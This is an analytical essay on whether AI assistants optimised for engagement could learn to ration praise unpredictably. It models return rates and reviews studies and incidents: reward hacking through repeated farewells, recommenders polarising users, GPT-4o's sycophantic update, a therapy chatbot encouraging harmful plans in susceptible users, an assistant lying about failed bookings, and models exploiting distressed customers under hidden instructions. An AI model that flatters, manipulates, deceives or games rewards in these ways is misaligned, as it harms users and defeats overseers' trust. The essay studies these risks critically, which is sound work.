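The first user comes back most often at a praise rate of 75 per cent. If the base chance of return is 50 per cent, this user comes back 72.5 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent under constant praise. The advantage is small, even with numbers that favour rationing. The other two users come back most often when the assistant always praises them.

The model also gives the assistant no reason to praise weak essays in place of strong ones, because it sets only how often praise should come. If a user wrote five strong essays out of ten, an algorithm could reach the ideal rate of 75 per cent by praising all five and half of the weak ones. If three out of four were strong, an honest assistant could reach the same rate. Passing over strong work would help only if the user could already tell which essays were strong, since deserved praise would then be no surprise.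 But that user would also be the most likely to notice that the praise was arbitrary.

### One reply or many

Single-turn optimisation would never find the 75 per cent praise rate. E is already fixed on any one turn, so the algorithm only compares the chance of return with and without praise. Praise raises that chance by g(1 − E) + lE, which is positive whatever the user expects. For the user who enjoys surprise, the difference is 20 percentage points when E is 0.75. The algorithm therefore always praises, E climbs to 1, and the surprise disappears. The return rate ends up at 70 per cent instead of a possible 72.5 per cent because the training ignores how praise changes the user's later expectations.

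In the following example, an algorithm would need to count at least the next eight replies to favour withholding praise. Suppose that E moves a twentieth of the way towards each new result, and that users who miss a visit can still come back later. The assistant has always praised this user, so E is 1. A reply without praise lowers the chance of return from 70 to 60 per cent. It also lowers E to 0.95, which makes the next praise slightly surprising and raises the chance of return to 71.5 per cent. This gain of 1.5 points shrinks by a twentieth with each further reply, as E recovers. The initial loss is 10 points, and the gains add up to about 9 points after seven replies, just over 10 after eight, and 30 in the end.

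A company comparing two finished versions would face an even longer delay. Suppose it moves some of these users from constant praise to praise given at random 75 per cent of the time. At first they are disappointed often and surprised very little, so the new version does worse on each of its first 14 replies. It then does better, but takes 33 replies to make up for the early losses, which is more than a month for someone who uses the assistant once a day. A shorter test would favour constant praise unless the company ignored the early results.

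Long-horizon optimisation is therefore necessary for rationing in this model, though the long horizon could come from the choice of version rather than from training. It isn't sufficient, because an algorithm would always praise the two users who don't enjoy surprise more than they hate disappointment, however far ahead it looked.

### Are real users like this?

People often mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it, which psychologists call loss aversion. If this applies to approval, l is greater than g and the case for rationing fails. Aronson and Linder's experiment suggests it does, since the evaluator lost more liking by turning cool than she gained by turning warm. The women in Whitchurch's dating study seem more like the user who enjoys surprise, since they were most attracted to men whose liking was uncertain. Neither experiment measured whether anyone came back, so g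 and l remain unknown for approval from an assistant.

Rationing praise is riskier when users can switch to a rival assistant. The calculations above assume a disappointed user can return later, but some will have switched for good. The company then loses all their later visits, including those on which it would have benefited from their lower expectations. With the same numbers, withholding praise from a user who has always received it is worthwhile only if that user would otherwise return at least about nine times in ten. The user in the example returns seven times in ten, so the assistant should keep praising. Rationing would be more likely to work with people who use an assistant out of strong habit or have no alternative. This fits the experiment with two money buttons, in which irregular rewards did better only when the alternative was poor.

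Users might also get tired of praise. *Ads that Stick* (2025) models a similar effect for advertisements, in which each ad a person has already seen reduces their response to the next one, and the reduction fades with time. Suppose praise loses half its effect if the last praise came one reply earlier, a quarter if it was two earlier, and an eighth if it was three earlier. Two praises with gaps of two replies before each then lose a total of half of one praise's effect, while two with gaps of one and three replies lose five eighths. Spacing the praise evenly is therefore better.

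Satiation is therefore a reason for an algorithm to hold back praise even from users who dislike surprises. But it is a reason to use a steady rhythm, much like the one RaCaS used, rather than the unpredictable pattern that people usually worry about. Kirk's finding that a warm assistant became less appealing over a month could reflect either satiation or the loss of surprise, and an algorithm would learn a different pattern in each case.

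A single expectation, E, is also a crude description of what people learn. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) analysed a large dataset on how people learn from rewards and found that successful models needed several flexible memories of the past, which casts doubt on models that update one running prediction. In *Data driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans*, LaFollette et al. present a nonlinear model that predicted people's behaviour better than the traditional formulas in eight of nine datasets.

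If the assistant saves its warmth for users who seem about to leave, users can notice the pattern if they remember the order of events, but not if they remember only how warm the assistant was on average.

### Raising the score by changing the user

In the model, rationing praise works by lowering the user's expectations, which makes the user easier to please without making the assistant any better. Researchers who study recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on sites such as YouTube, have worried about this kind of gain for some time.

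In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a news recommender that showed each user 30 articles from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources, with the goal of getting as many clicks as possible. Based on studies of social media, they made simulated users more likely to click on articles from their own side after seeing articles from the opposing side.

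The algorithm learned to exploit this. With a left-wing user, it spent most of the first quarter finding out the user's politics. It then showed mainly right-wing articles, although they earned few clicks, and spent the second half showing left-wing articles, which the user now clicked on more. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It couldn't polarise centrists, so it showed them what they liked. An algorithm can therefore accept a loss now to make a user more responsive later, as rationing praise requires.

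In the simulation, a much simpler program earned about as many clicks as the learning algorithm by recommending the first ten articles at random and then keeping to whichever source had done best. Yet the learning algorithm learned the polarising strategy every time the researchers retrained it. An algorithm may therefore learn to manipulate users even when a safe strategy does nearly as well, so the small advantage of rationing in the praise model wouldn't by itself rule rationing out. However, Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple learning method that is guaranteed to find the best strategy eventually. The neural networks in commercial systems have no such guarantee and might learn a simpler strategy instead.

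They also distinguish what an algorithm could learn from what it has learned. They call user tampering learnable if changing the user's preferences would bring more reward. By their definition, a trained system exploits it only if it behaves differently from a system trained the same way in a world where its actions didn't affect users' preferences. For praise, the comparison would be with an assistant trained on users whose expectations never change. If both assistants held back the same praise, lowering users' expectations wouldn't be the reason.

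#### Longer horizons can help as well as harm

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that ignoring users' later behaviour altogether is not necessarily the safest choice for companies. A longer horizon does, however, let a system learn forms of influence that take many steps, and gives it time to make up their initial loss of reward. In one of the paper's examples, a recommender can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob's first reaction gives the system a reward of −100, but once he has changed, each further piece of conspiracy content earns it 100. A system that looks one step ahead therefore leaves him alone, while one that looks three steps ahead gets more total reward by converting him.

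But a longer horizon can also reveal the drawbacks of influencing users. Clickbait gets clicks at first but makes people trust the site less later. A recommender that optimises only for the next click will always choose it, while one that optimises over a longer period can learn to avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

Suppose users take a few weeks to lower their expectations of praise and a year to realise that the praise means nothing. An algorithm judged on the next reply would flatter them, one judged on the next three months might ration praise, and one judged on several years might learn to be honest. No single evaluation period is safe for every kind of user.

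Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simplified users who have two possible states of mind and can't return to the first once they leave it. If the system's long-run average reward is higher in the second state than it could be in the first, a system that optimises over a long enough period will move the user there. The result doesn't cover the praise model directly, because a user's expectations can rise again, but the trade-off is the same.

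It is also unclear whether the user's opinion should count before or after their expectations change. A user who has come to expect little is sincerely delighted by an occasional compliment, so satisfaction scores would rise. But the same user might have objected at the start to an assistant that lowered their expectations on purpose. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences a system should serve. Each either allows unwanted influence or makes the system so cautious that it may do nothing useful.

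#### Short-sighted training can leak

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether training on immediate reward alone stops a system from giving up reward now to get more later. Their learners played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against their own previous move. Cooperating lost them half a point immediately and gained them a full point on the next turn. In the praise model, withholding praise likewise brings a small loss first and a larger gain later.

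Most learners trained only on the immediate reward did not cooperate, as the researchers intended. The researchers then added a second process that regularly replaced the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth. The learners then often cooperated, especially when there were many of them, even though the reward each was trained on hadn't changed. Those that happened to cooperate had improved their own situations, so they scored well and were copied.

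The second process resembles how a company chooses which version of an assistant to release. But each learner in this game had only one adjustable number, which set how often it cooperated, whereas rationing praise would require more complicated behaviour from an assistant.

One common learning method failed the test without any selection: in three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. A learner that cooperates now has usually just cooperated, so it receives the reward from its last move and wrongly attributes it to the current one. An assistant could make the same mistake if users' reactions to each reply partly depended on how it had treated them before.

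Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if the behaviour would raise the score, revealed if the training method could produce a system that acts on it, and pursued if the trained system does act on it. In the praise model, the incentive to ration is present for the user who enjoys surprise, but single-turn training normally hides it. Selection between versions could reveal it even if nobody changes what the training rewards.

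Their proposed remedy was to keep moving learners between copies of the game, so that if one learner gave up reward now for more later, the next learner received the later reward. This worked in the simple tests but not in a more realistic simulation of news recommendation, where users' interests and loyalty could change. A company could try something similar by assigning a version of its assistant to each conversation instead of to each user. Each version would then meet users whose expectations the other versions had helped to shape, and a version that rationed praise would get less of the benefit.

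### Learning from late and noisy feedback

Real feedback is much harder to learn from than the scores in these simulations. A user who returns next week may have read 50 replies this week, each with its own facts, length and tone. The algorithm has to work out which replies influenced the user's return. This is called the credit assignment problem. Users will mostly return for reasons unrelated to praise, such as needing help with another essay.

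In the praise model, one reply without praise raised the chance of return after the next reply by 1.5 percentage points. A company would need about 14,400 users in each of two groups to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Detecting the 2.5-point difference between the settled 75 per cent version and constant praise would take about 5,100 in each. A large company could easily run either test. But a training algorithm has to separate the effect of praise from the effects of everything else in the replies, without being set up in advance to test praise.

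Companies can avoid some of the delay by rewarding early signs of a good long-term outcome. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a recommender that credits each item with what the user does afterwards in the session, giving less weight to later actions. It also subtracts points for behaviour that predicts poor long-term outcomes. Such signals would help an assistant learn from more than one reply, but they might work against rationing, because disappointment tends to show quickly, in a complaint or an abandoned conversation, while the benefit of lower expectations is spread thinly over many later visits.

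A company could also train its assistant on simulated users, as Dezfouli and colleagues did with their adversary. The assistant could then practise without limit, but the practice would be useful only if the simulated users behaved like real people. When Dezfouli's team tested an adversary trained against a standard learning formula on their simulated human players, the target's share of choices fell to 58 per cent. Dan and Loewenstein found the same weakness in their simulations. A fixed schedule designed for the right model of the player drew 64 per cent of choices to the target, while one designed for the wrong model drew 53 per cent. That was less than the 55 per cent drawn by simply putting the target's rewards first and the other option's last.

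Records from a flattering assistant would be a poor basis for simulating users, because they contain few cases of withheld praise. The simulated users' reactions to those cases would be mostly guesswork, and an algorithm might learn to exploit the errors. Before training the adversary for the trust game, Dezfouli and colleagues had 232 people play with a partner whose repayments were random. A company that wanted reliable simulated users would probably need a similar experiment, in which its assistant gave or withheld praise at random.

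## What have chatbots optimised for approval and engagement learned to do?

Meta and OpenAI have both reported that their chatbots became warmer when tuned to please large numbers of real people. The chatbots also developed some odd habits, which varied with the user reaction the company measured.

### Training on hearts

Users of Meta AI, Meta's general-purpose assistant, can press on a reply to give it a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained the assistant to earn more hearts. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, but Meta has enough users to learn from these reactions, and a heart is easier to interpret than most others.

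Hearts also predicted whether people came back. New users whose first-day ratio of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week. The figure for thumbs-up clicks was 5 per cent. This doesn't show that earning hearts brings people back, because people who already like an assistant will probably both give hearts and return. Any effect would also be tiny. If the ratio means hearts per reply, going from one heart per thousand replies to two would raise the odds of return by less than a tenth of one per cent.

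The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples, each containing up to ten turns of conversation, the assistant's reply, and whether the user gave it a heart. When they checked the reward model against ten earlier versions of the assistant, its predictions closely tracked the changes in real hearts (a correlation of 0.95).

Next they trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight on hearts. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. Meta randomly assigned users to a version, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

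| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 1,000 | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | 1,097 | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | 1,280 | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7 per cent in the moderate version and 28 per cent in the aggressive one. The smaller gain is uncertain and could be anywhere from about 1 to 19 per cent. The larger gain is well supported, but that version's helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but didn't get longer. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

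The rise in goodbyes is a case of reward hacking. Users often give a heart as they sign off, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The aggressive version sometimes repeated its farewells turn after turn when a user typed something unclear. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and one reply to a greeting told the user how nice it had been to chat. But goodbyes can't explain much of the gain in hearts. If they earn twice as many hearts as the average reply, the extra goodbyes would raise the total by only about 2 per cent. The cheerful tone is a more likely source of the rest.

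Training on a satisfaction signal produced an assistant that rushed users to end conversations, whereas the companion apps studied in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) sometimes pressed users to stay when they said goodbye.

Rationing approval would have been hard to learn from hearts. The reward model's input included earlier turns, so it could in principle have learned that a compliment earns more hearts after several cool replies. But the training was single-turn, so it didn't reward the assistant for giving cool replies that would make a later compliment earn more hearts.

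### Counting the next message

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an older experiment that used almost the opposite signal. It took place at Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with fictional characters and virtual friends. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent another message. In a conversation with ten replies, the first nine were therefore successes and the last was a failure, even if it was a farewell that might have earned a heart at Meta.

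The team didn't retrain the chatbot on this signal. The chatbot wrote several candidate replies, and the app showed the user the one the reward model scored highest. Conversations became up to 70 per cent longer. In a separate 30-day test of new users, retention rose by more than 30 per cent. Irvine and colleagues regarded retention as what companies ultimately want to improve, but found it slow and expensive to measure because each user has to stay with the same chatbot for the whole period.

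People may have talked longer because the chatbot was warmer, told a better story or ended each reply with a question, and conversation length alone can't distinguish these. The experiment shows that a company can raise retention without training on retention itself, by rewarding something that happens seconds after each reply. A company that just wants its users back therefore has less need for long-horizon optimisation, and is less likely to teach its chatbot to ration approval by accident.

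### Fifteen versions of Meta's characters

Meta also lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It openly tunes these characters for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model. Meta developed seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight by April 2025.

Most of the reward came from a reward model trained on the choices of paid annotators, who picked the more engaging of two replies. For each new version, the team took recent conversations from real users, generated several replies to each, and kept the highest-scoring reply if it was good enough. The new version learned to imitate these replies, and further training then raised its scores directly. This further training was single-turn, meaning each example was a fixed piece of conversation and only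 the final reply earned a reward.

Meta judged the finished versions over a much longer period, using seven-day A/B tests with two main measures. Breadth was the share of measurement periods in which a user engaged at all, and depth was the amount of engagement among people who engaged at least once. Seven of the eight released versions improved both. The largest gains were 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth.

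Depth can be misleading because it leaves out people who never came. Suppose 50 people send ten messages each in a week and another 50 send two each, an average of six. If half of the light users leave, the average among those who remain rises to 7.3, although nobody has sent more messages. An assistant that rationed approval might raise depth in this way, by keeping its most devoted users and driving others off. But breadth would then fall, and it rose in Meta's successful versions.

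#### Could a week of testing have selected rationing?

CharacterFlywheel is a real example of single-turn training combined with selection over a longer period, the combination that could allow rationing to develop. Its tests were also long enough for a version that rationed praise to make up for its early losses, at least with heavy users. In the praise model described earlier, this took 33 replies, which someone who gets five replies a day would reach within a week.

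The rest of the process also made the pattern unlikely to appear. Only the best of several candidate replies was kept, so a cool reply would get through only if annotators would find its coolness engaging at that moment. A reply that only made a later compliment more exciting would be rejected. Training for each version also started again from Meta's Llama 3.1 model, so an accidental habit could pass to the next version only through examples that had passed this filter. With only eight released versions, the pattern also had very few chances to develop.

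The tone did change. Another language model rated about 45 per cent of replies as positive in sentiment in the first version and 60 per cent in the last. Preachy replies became less common, and the share of users' harmless requests that the characters refused fell from over 20 per cent to under 5. Meta also added image generation, which raised breadth by 1.7 per cent when it first appeared. Warmth therefore can't account for all the gains in engagement, and the study doesn't separate its effect from those of the other changes.

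#### Version 12

One release, version 12, failed, leaving breadth almost unchanged (up 0.05 per cent) and lowering depth by 2.9 per cent. It had looked excellent beforehand, when a reward model trained on users' conversations scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7 per cent of the time. A second reward model, trained on conversations inside the company, scored them higher only 43.7 per cent of the time. Emoji use had also risen sharply in versions 11 and 12.

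Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited the first reward model's mistakes. They now treat any win rate above 65 per cent as a warning. This also limits how much a single round of training can change the characters' manner, including any shift towards an elaborate pattern of approval.

#### Why Meta stopped short of training on users' reactions

The CharacterFlywheel team also built models to predict users' own behaviour, such as whether they would send another message within ten minutes or click thumbs up. It used two of these models to help choose training examples, but decided against rewarding the characters directly for such reactions. Nie and colleagues give four reasons for this decision.

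Users often give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to the sensible clarifying question before it, so a model trained on those clicks undervalues the question. Users also tend to click at the end of a conversation, where compliments and "good night" are common, which causes the same problem as Meta's hearts. The balance of positive and negative reactions differs widely between uses such as romantic role-play and making pictures, so a model can do well by recognising the use and ignoring the quality of the reply. A user who was already happy also tends to react well to whatever comes next, and the model credits the latest reply for that mood.

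The first and last of these are examples of the credit assignment problem in a commercial product. A company that can't reliably tell whether a thumbs-up is for the latest reply or the one before it is unlikely to notice that a reserved reply on Monday made a compliment on Thursday more welcome.

A smaller experiment by the same team suggests another obstacle. They removed every emoji from the text the reward model saw, so that emojis could not earn reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the models' strong tendency to copy the style of earlier turns. If the same is true of warmth, a friendly conversation will tend to stay friendly, and an assistant would need a fairly strong incentive to alternate between warm and cool.

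### The version OpenAI called HH

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-documented case of a company choosing a chatbot partly because people returned to it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful with high scores for intelligence and safety. Test users preferred one of these, known inside the company as HH, and returned to it more often.

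The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH, a new version of the chatbot, was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users. OpenAI released it anyway on April 25. Users soon mocked it. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By that Sunday the company had decided to go back to GG, a version from late March. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic.

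OpenAI blames a combination of changes, including a new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and better use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company had no specific test for sycophancy before launch. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler explanation from inside OpenAI, that training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked.

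HH shows that a return rate can influence which chatbot hundreds of millions of people get. It is much weaker evidence about why people returned, because the candidates also differed in areas such as memory, science and coding, and OpenAI hasn't published how much return visits differed. The version that won by this measure praised nearly everything. If withholding praise had been an easy way to bring users back, one might have expected a candidate that praised less to do better, although nobody knows whether any of them did praise less.

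Users caught HH's flattery within two days because praise for a soggy cereal cafe is plainly absurd. An assistant that rationed approval would criticise some ideas, including good ones, and users would find it harder to show that anything was wrong. Complaints would therefore protect a company less from rationing than they did from flattery.

#### What OpenAI says it optimises for

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success, and explains that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company says it cares more about whether users leave having done what they came for. But it also looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that people come back to something useful.

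The statement is partly reasonable, but HH is an obvious problem for it because people came back to HH more, and OpenAI later judged it worse. OpenAI says it has since changed how it uses feedback and is working on better measures of long-term usefulness.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" over competition, with goals that included increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. The evidence shows that OpenAI tracks return visits, sets targets for them, and had at least once counted them as a factor in choosing between versions, but it doesn't show that the company trains ChatGPT on them.

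### Learning whom to please

The products described so far treated their users much alike. But if people respond differently to approval, a system can gain more by telling them apart. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed that a model can learn to tell users apart from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone. This early experiment used small models, and language models also played the users.

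In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as abuse drugs. Most rewarded sensible advice, but a few rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to do it. The background information about these few users included hints that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot.

Suppose that 2 users in 100 give a thumbs-up only when a chatbot encourages their harmful plans, and the other 98 only when it gives sensible advice. Encouraging everyone earns 2 thumbs-ups, advising everyone sensibly earns 98, and telling the two groups apart earns 100. When only 2 per cent of users were susceptible to such encouragement, that small gain was enough for the model to learn to encourage their harmful plans and give everyone else normal advice. It still did this when the background information didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible. On standard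 tests for sycophancy and toxicity, it scored the same as before training.

The researchers' precautions had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety training data made little difference in the therapy setting, even when it made up as much as three quarters of the total. They also used another language model to screen out bad examples. In a second setting, where the assistant had learned to lie about failed bookings, the screening stopped the lies, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of their trips.

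#### Does this count as rationing?

The therapy chatbot's behaviour is more accurately called targeted flattery than rationed approval. It steadily encouraged susceptible users and steadily cautioned the others, so no user was left wondering when approval would come next. Taken across all users, its behaviour does fit the wording of the definition of rationed approval, since the amount of approval varied for reasons other than merit and the variation lasted because it earned better ratings.

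The result still matters for rationing, because an assistant might need to choose which users to ration praise for. In the praise model, only people who enjoy a surprise more than they mind a disappointment come back more often when praise is irregular. Williams and colleagues show that a model can learn in training to identify a small minority of users from hints in the conversation. Their method could find the reply that each kind of user liked best at that moment, but it would have had to look further ahead to discover who would come back more often if praise were withheld. In exploratory runs of up to ten steps, training was unstable and harmful behaviour increased no more than with one or two steps. The researchers attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make such manipulation more effective.

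#### Later work on targeting

*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) describes similar training with simulated audiences in sales, elections and social media. As the models got better at winning over these audiences, they behaved worse, and some of their strategies became openly unsafe. The damage from optimising for an audience's reactions is therefore not limited to therapy chatbots or thumbs-up ratings.

More recent models don't need the training. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the role of a company's customer assistant and added one sentence of hidden instructions. In one case, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without the instruction, the assistant recommended the refund all 20 times. When the researchers told it to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's lack of money as a reason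 to take the voucher.

Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the company's option, and 12 used customers' distress or money troubles to do it. Jiang and colleagues measured this by comparing each message from a distressed or hard-up customer with a matching one from a customer who was calm or had plenty of money. Among the nine open-source models, distress raised the rate of exploitation by 6.7 percentage points and money trouble raised it by 10.4. The models exploited customers who admitted to knowing little slightly less than knowledgeable ones, so not every apparent weakness made exploitation more common. One of the newest models, GPT-6.1 Sol, almost never pushed the company's option.

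These models were following instructions and hadn't learned the behaviour from users' reactions. The study was also about sales advice, not praise. But it suggests that operators could easily design a chatbot to ration approval. An operator who wanted a companion to be warmer to lonely users, or cooler to devoted ones, could probably get most models to do it with a one-sentence instruction.

### Training over whole conversations

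A chatbot can learn to ration approval only if its training reward counts what happens after its next reply. Since 2025, several teams have trained chatbots with such rewards, using simulated users that can hold thousands of conversations.

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a small model at the Chinese company Tencent to comfort people. A language model played each user, with a personality, a problem and a hidden wish. After every reply, this simulated user updated an emotion score on a scale of 0 to 100. Conversations lasted up to ten turns, and the final score was the reward for the whole conversation. On a similar test, training raised the best version's average score from 13.3 to 79.2.

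The chatbot learned to praise and empathise much more. It still rarely gave advice, but advice went from making the simulated users feel worse at the start of training to making them feel slightly better by the end, apparently because its timing had improved. A chatbot can therefore learn from a conversation's outcome when to do something as well as how often. Rationing approval would require the same kind of skill, though here it benefited the user.

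With a reward based on the final score, a chatbot could even be cool for seven turns and warm for three. In Aronson and Linder's experiment, people preferred a critic who warmed to them over someone who had been kind throughout. The results don't suggest that the chatbots did this, but the researchers counted the share of turns that contained praise, which wouldn't show whether the praise came mostly at the end. They also stopped a conversation if the emotion score fell to zero, so a very cool opening was risky.

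Google has used simulated users to train assistants for ordinary tasks. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) describes simulators built from about 130,000 real ChatGPT conversations. Before writing each message, the simulated user privately rates the last reply from 1 to 5, mainly on whether it did what the user asked. Training an assistant to raise the average rating over a conversation improved satisfaction and took less than half the computing power of a method that used a separate judge.

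When ratings are averaged, a cool reply lowers the average at first and raises it overall only if it increases later ratings by more. For that to happen, the simulated users would have to react to the contrast between cool and warm replies as real people do. They may have had little chance to learn this, because they were trained on conversations with an assistant that was polite to everyone. The real users in those conversations were also focused on other things, criticising the assistant in about 14 per cent of their messages and praising it in just over 1 per cent.

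Role-play is closer to companionship. *DynSess* (2026) compares training on whole sessions with training on single turns, and reports that people consistently rated ten-turn continuations higher after whole-session training. The characters learned to move the story forward instead of passively responding. An AI companion that takes the initiative gives its user a reason other than approval to continue. If a company rewarded long conversations, this skill would compete with rationing approval as a way to prolong them.

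#### Nobody here trained on next week's visit

All of these conversations end after a few turns, and the simulated user never decides whether to come back the next day. None of the chatbots described above learned directly from return visits. Han and colleagues list retention as a signal to explore in future and warn that such distant outcomes are hard to model. Nie and colleagues leave better multi-turn training to later work.

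Recommender systems have got further. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, a paper from Pinterest, looked for behaviour within a visit that predicted when a barely active user would become a regular one. Saving pictures and exploring related ones in depth were good signs. Clicks also looked like a good sign, but proved to be a bad one after the paper adjusted for how much each person had seen. Rewarding the better signs raised retention in live tests, and Pinterest now uses the method in several parts of its service.

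A chatbot company could copy this, and the early sign it chose to reward would largely determine what the chatbot learned. If people who thank an assistant tend to return, rewarding thanks would produce more flattery. If people who revise an essay and resubmit it tend to return, rewarding resubmissions might teach the assistant that a lukewarm verdict gets more of them than a glowing one. The assistant could then learn to withhold deserved praise without the company waiting a week for results, though its lukewarm verdicts could become as constant as the flattery.

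### Warmer is not the same as steadier

Meta's two systems, GPT-4o and the Tencent chatbot all became warmer when their makers optimised for people's reactions, or for simulated ones. Only HH seems to have come close to approving of everything. Sixty per cent positive replies, the figure for Meta's characters, is a long way from constant warmth. In the praise model, unpredictability depends on q(1 − q), where q is the share of replies with praise. This is 0.2475 at 45 per cent and 0.24 at 60 per cent, so for a user who couldn't tell what brought on a positive reply, the characters would have become more pleasant and hardly more predictable. (In practice much of the variation must come from the topic, or from users who had asked for a grumpy character.)

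Targeting appears in the experiments by Williams and Jiang, once through training and once through instructions. None of this work shows rationing, meaning approval that is unpredictable to the person receiving it and persists because it is unpredictable. This is only moderately reassuring, because the Meta and Tencent teams reported how warm their chatbots were overall, and an overall figure can't show whether the warmth came when a user was about to leave.

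## Do assistants in use today ration approval?

Nobody appears to have published a study that tracks one assistant's praise over repeated sessions while holding the quality of the user's work constant. Without that control, changes in praise might only reflect changes in the work. So there is no direct evidence that any assistant in use today rations approval, and nothing that rules it out.

Two papers each partly address this question. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) held the quality of the work constant but looked at short exchanges. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) followed people for four weeks but had no control over what they said.

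### Praise that barely follows quality

Vennemeyer and colleagues built 13,200 test cases, each pairing a user's background with a contribution of known quality. The contributions included right and wrong answers in maths, chemistry and economics, moral arguments already marked against a rubric, and grand-sounding sentences with almost no content. For each reply they added up the praise, sentence by sentence, and compared it with what the contribution deserved:

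excess praise = praise given − praise warranted (or zero, if that is negative)

More praise is warranted the more the work exceeds what one would expect from that person, so a five-year-old who gets a sum right deserves more than an engineer who does. The researchers fitted the formula to their own judgements of 1,000 replies. Two American schoolteachers who knew nothing about the formula agreed with those judgements only moderately, which is roughly what one would expect on a question of manners.

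By this measure, 12 per cent of replies from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 32 per cent from DeepSeek V4 Flash praised the user too much. (OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since.) Overpraise was concentrated in subjects without a right answer. Sonnet overpraised 42 per cent of moral arguments but only 0.3 per cent of chemistry answers. Adding "What do you think?" to the message raised the rate for Alibaba's Qwen3 from 20 to 38 per cent.

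The most relevant result for rationing comes from sorting the exchanges into ten groups by how much praise they deserved. From the lowest group to the highest, deserved praise rose about 200-fold, from 0.04 to 8.12. The praise given by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose only about fourfold, from 0.43 to 1.87, and the other three models adjusted their praise no more than GPT-5.4 did. The models overpraised poor work and, if the scale is reliable at its high end, underpraised excellent work.

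That looks much more like flattery than rationing, but averages can hide variation in praise. An assistant that gives every weak essay one unit of praise has the same average as one that gives two units to half of them and none to the rest. Vennemeyer and colleagues show that praise is loosely tied to quality, but they don't report how much replies to the same message differ, so we can't tell from their results whether praise is steady.

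Compton and Nagendran (2026), in *AI Should Not Only Be Helpful. It Should Be Contingent*, assume that assistants' approval is steady. Their essay, which offers an argument but no data, objects to "noncontingent approval", meaning approval that stays much the same whatever the user does. People learn to apologise or disagree well by seeing others react differently to good and bad attempts, and an assistant that approves of everything gives them nothing to learn from. This is nearly the opposite of the worry about rationing, but tying approval to how well the user has done would address both. Making approval more variable wouldn't be enough, because an assistant that became warmer whenever its user was about to leave would be responding to behaviour without teaching the user how to do better.

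### Four weeks with the same chatbot

Chu and colleagues analysed 386 conversations between 110 people and a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The participants talked to the chatbot weekly for four weeks, and it remembered earlier sessions. A language model sorted the users' messages by the kind of distress, need or belief they expressed, and the chatbot's replies into seven types, including caring, emotional validation, agreement, follow-up questions, and a single type covering pushback, boundary-setting and referral elsewhere. The researchers then estimated how likely each type of reply was after each type of message.

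When people described inner distress, the chance that the assistant asked a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week. The chance that it pushed back, set a boundary or referred them to outside help rose by about 4 points a week. Boundary-setting made up 55 per cent of that rise and referrals 37 per cent, so very little of it was disagreement. The mix of users' messages hardly changed over the month, so it doesn't explain either trend.

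Someone who confided in this chatbot every week might well feel that it was becoming less warm towards them. But the change was gradual, and it involved referring users elsewhere, which would be an odd way to keep them coming back. The analysis also looked only for trends across four weekly estimates, so it would have missed warmth that came and went within a conversation.

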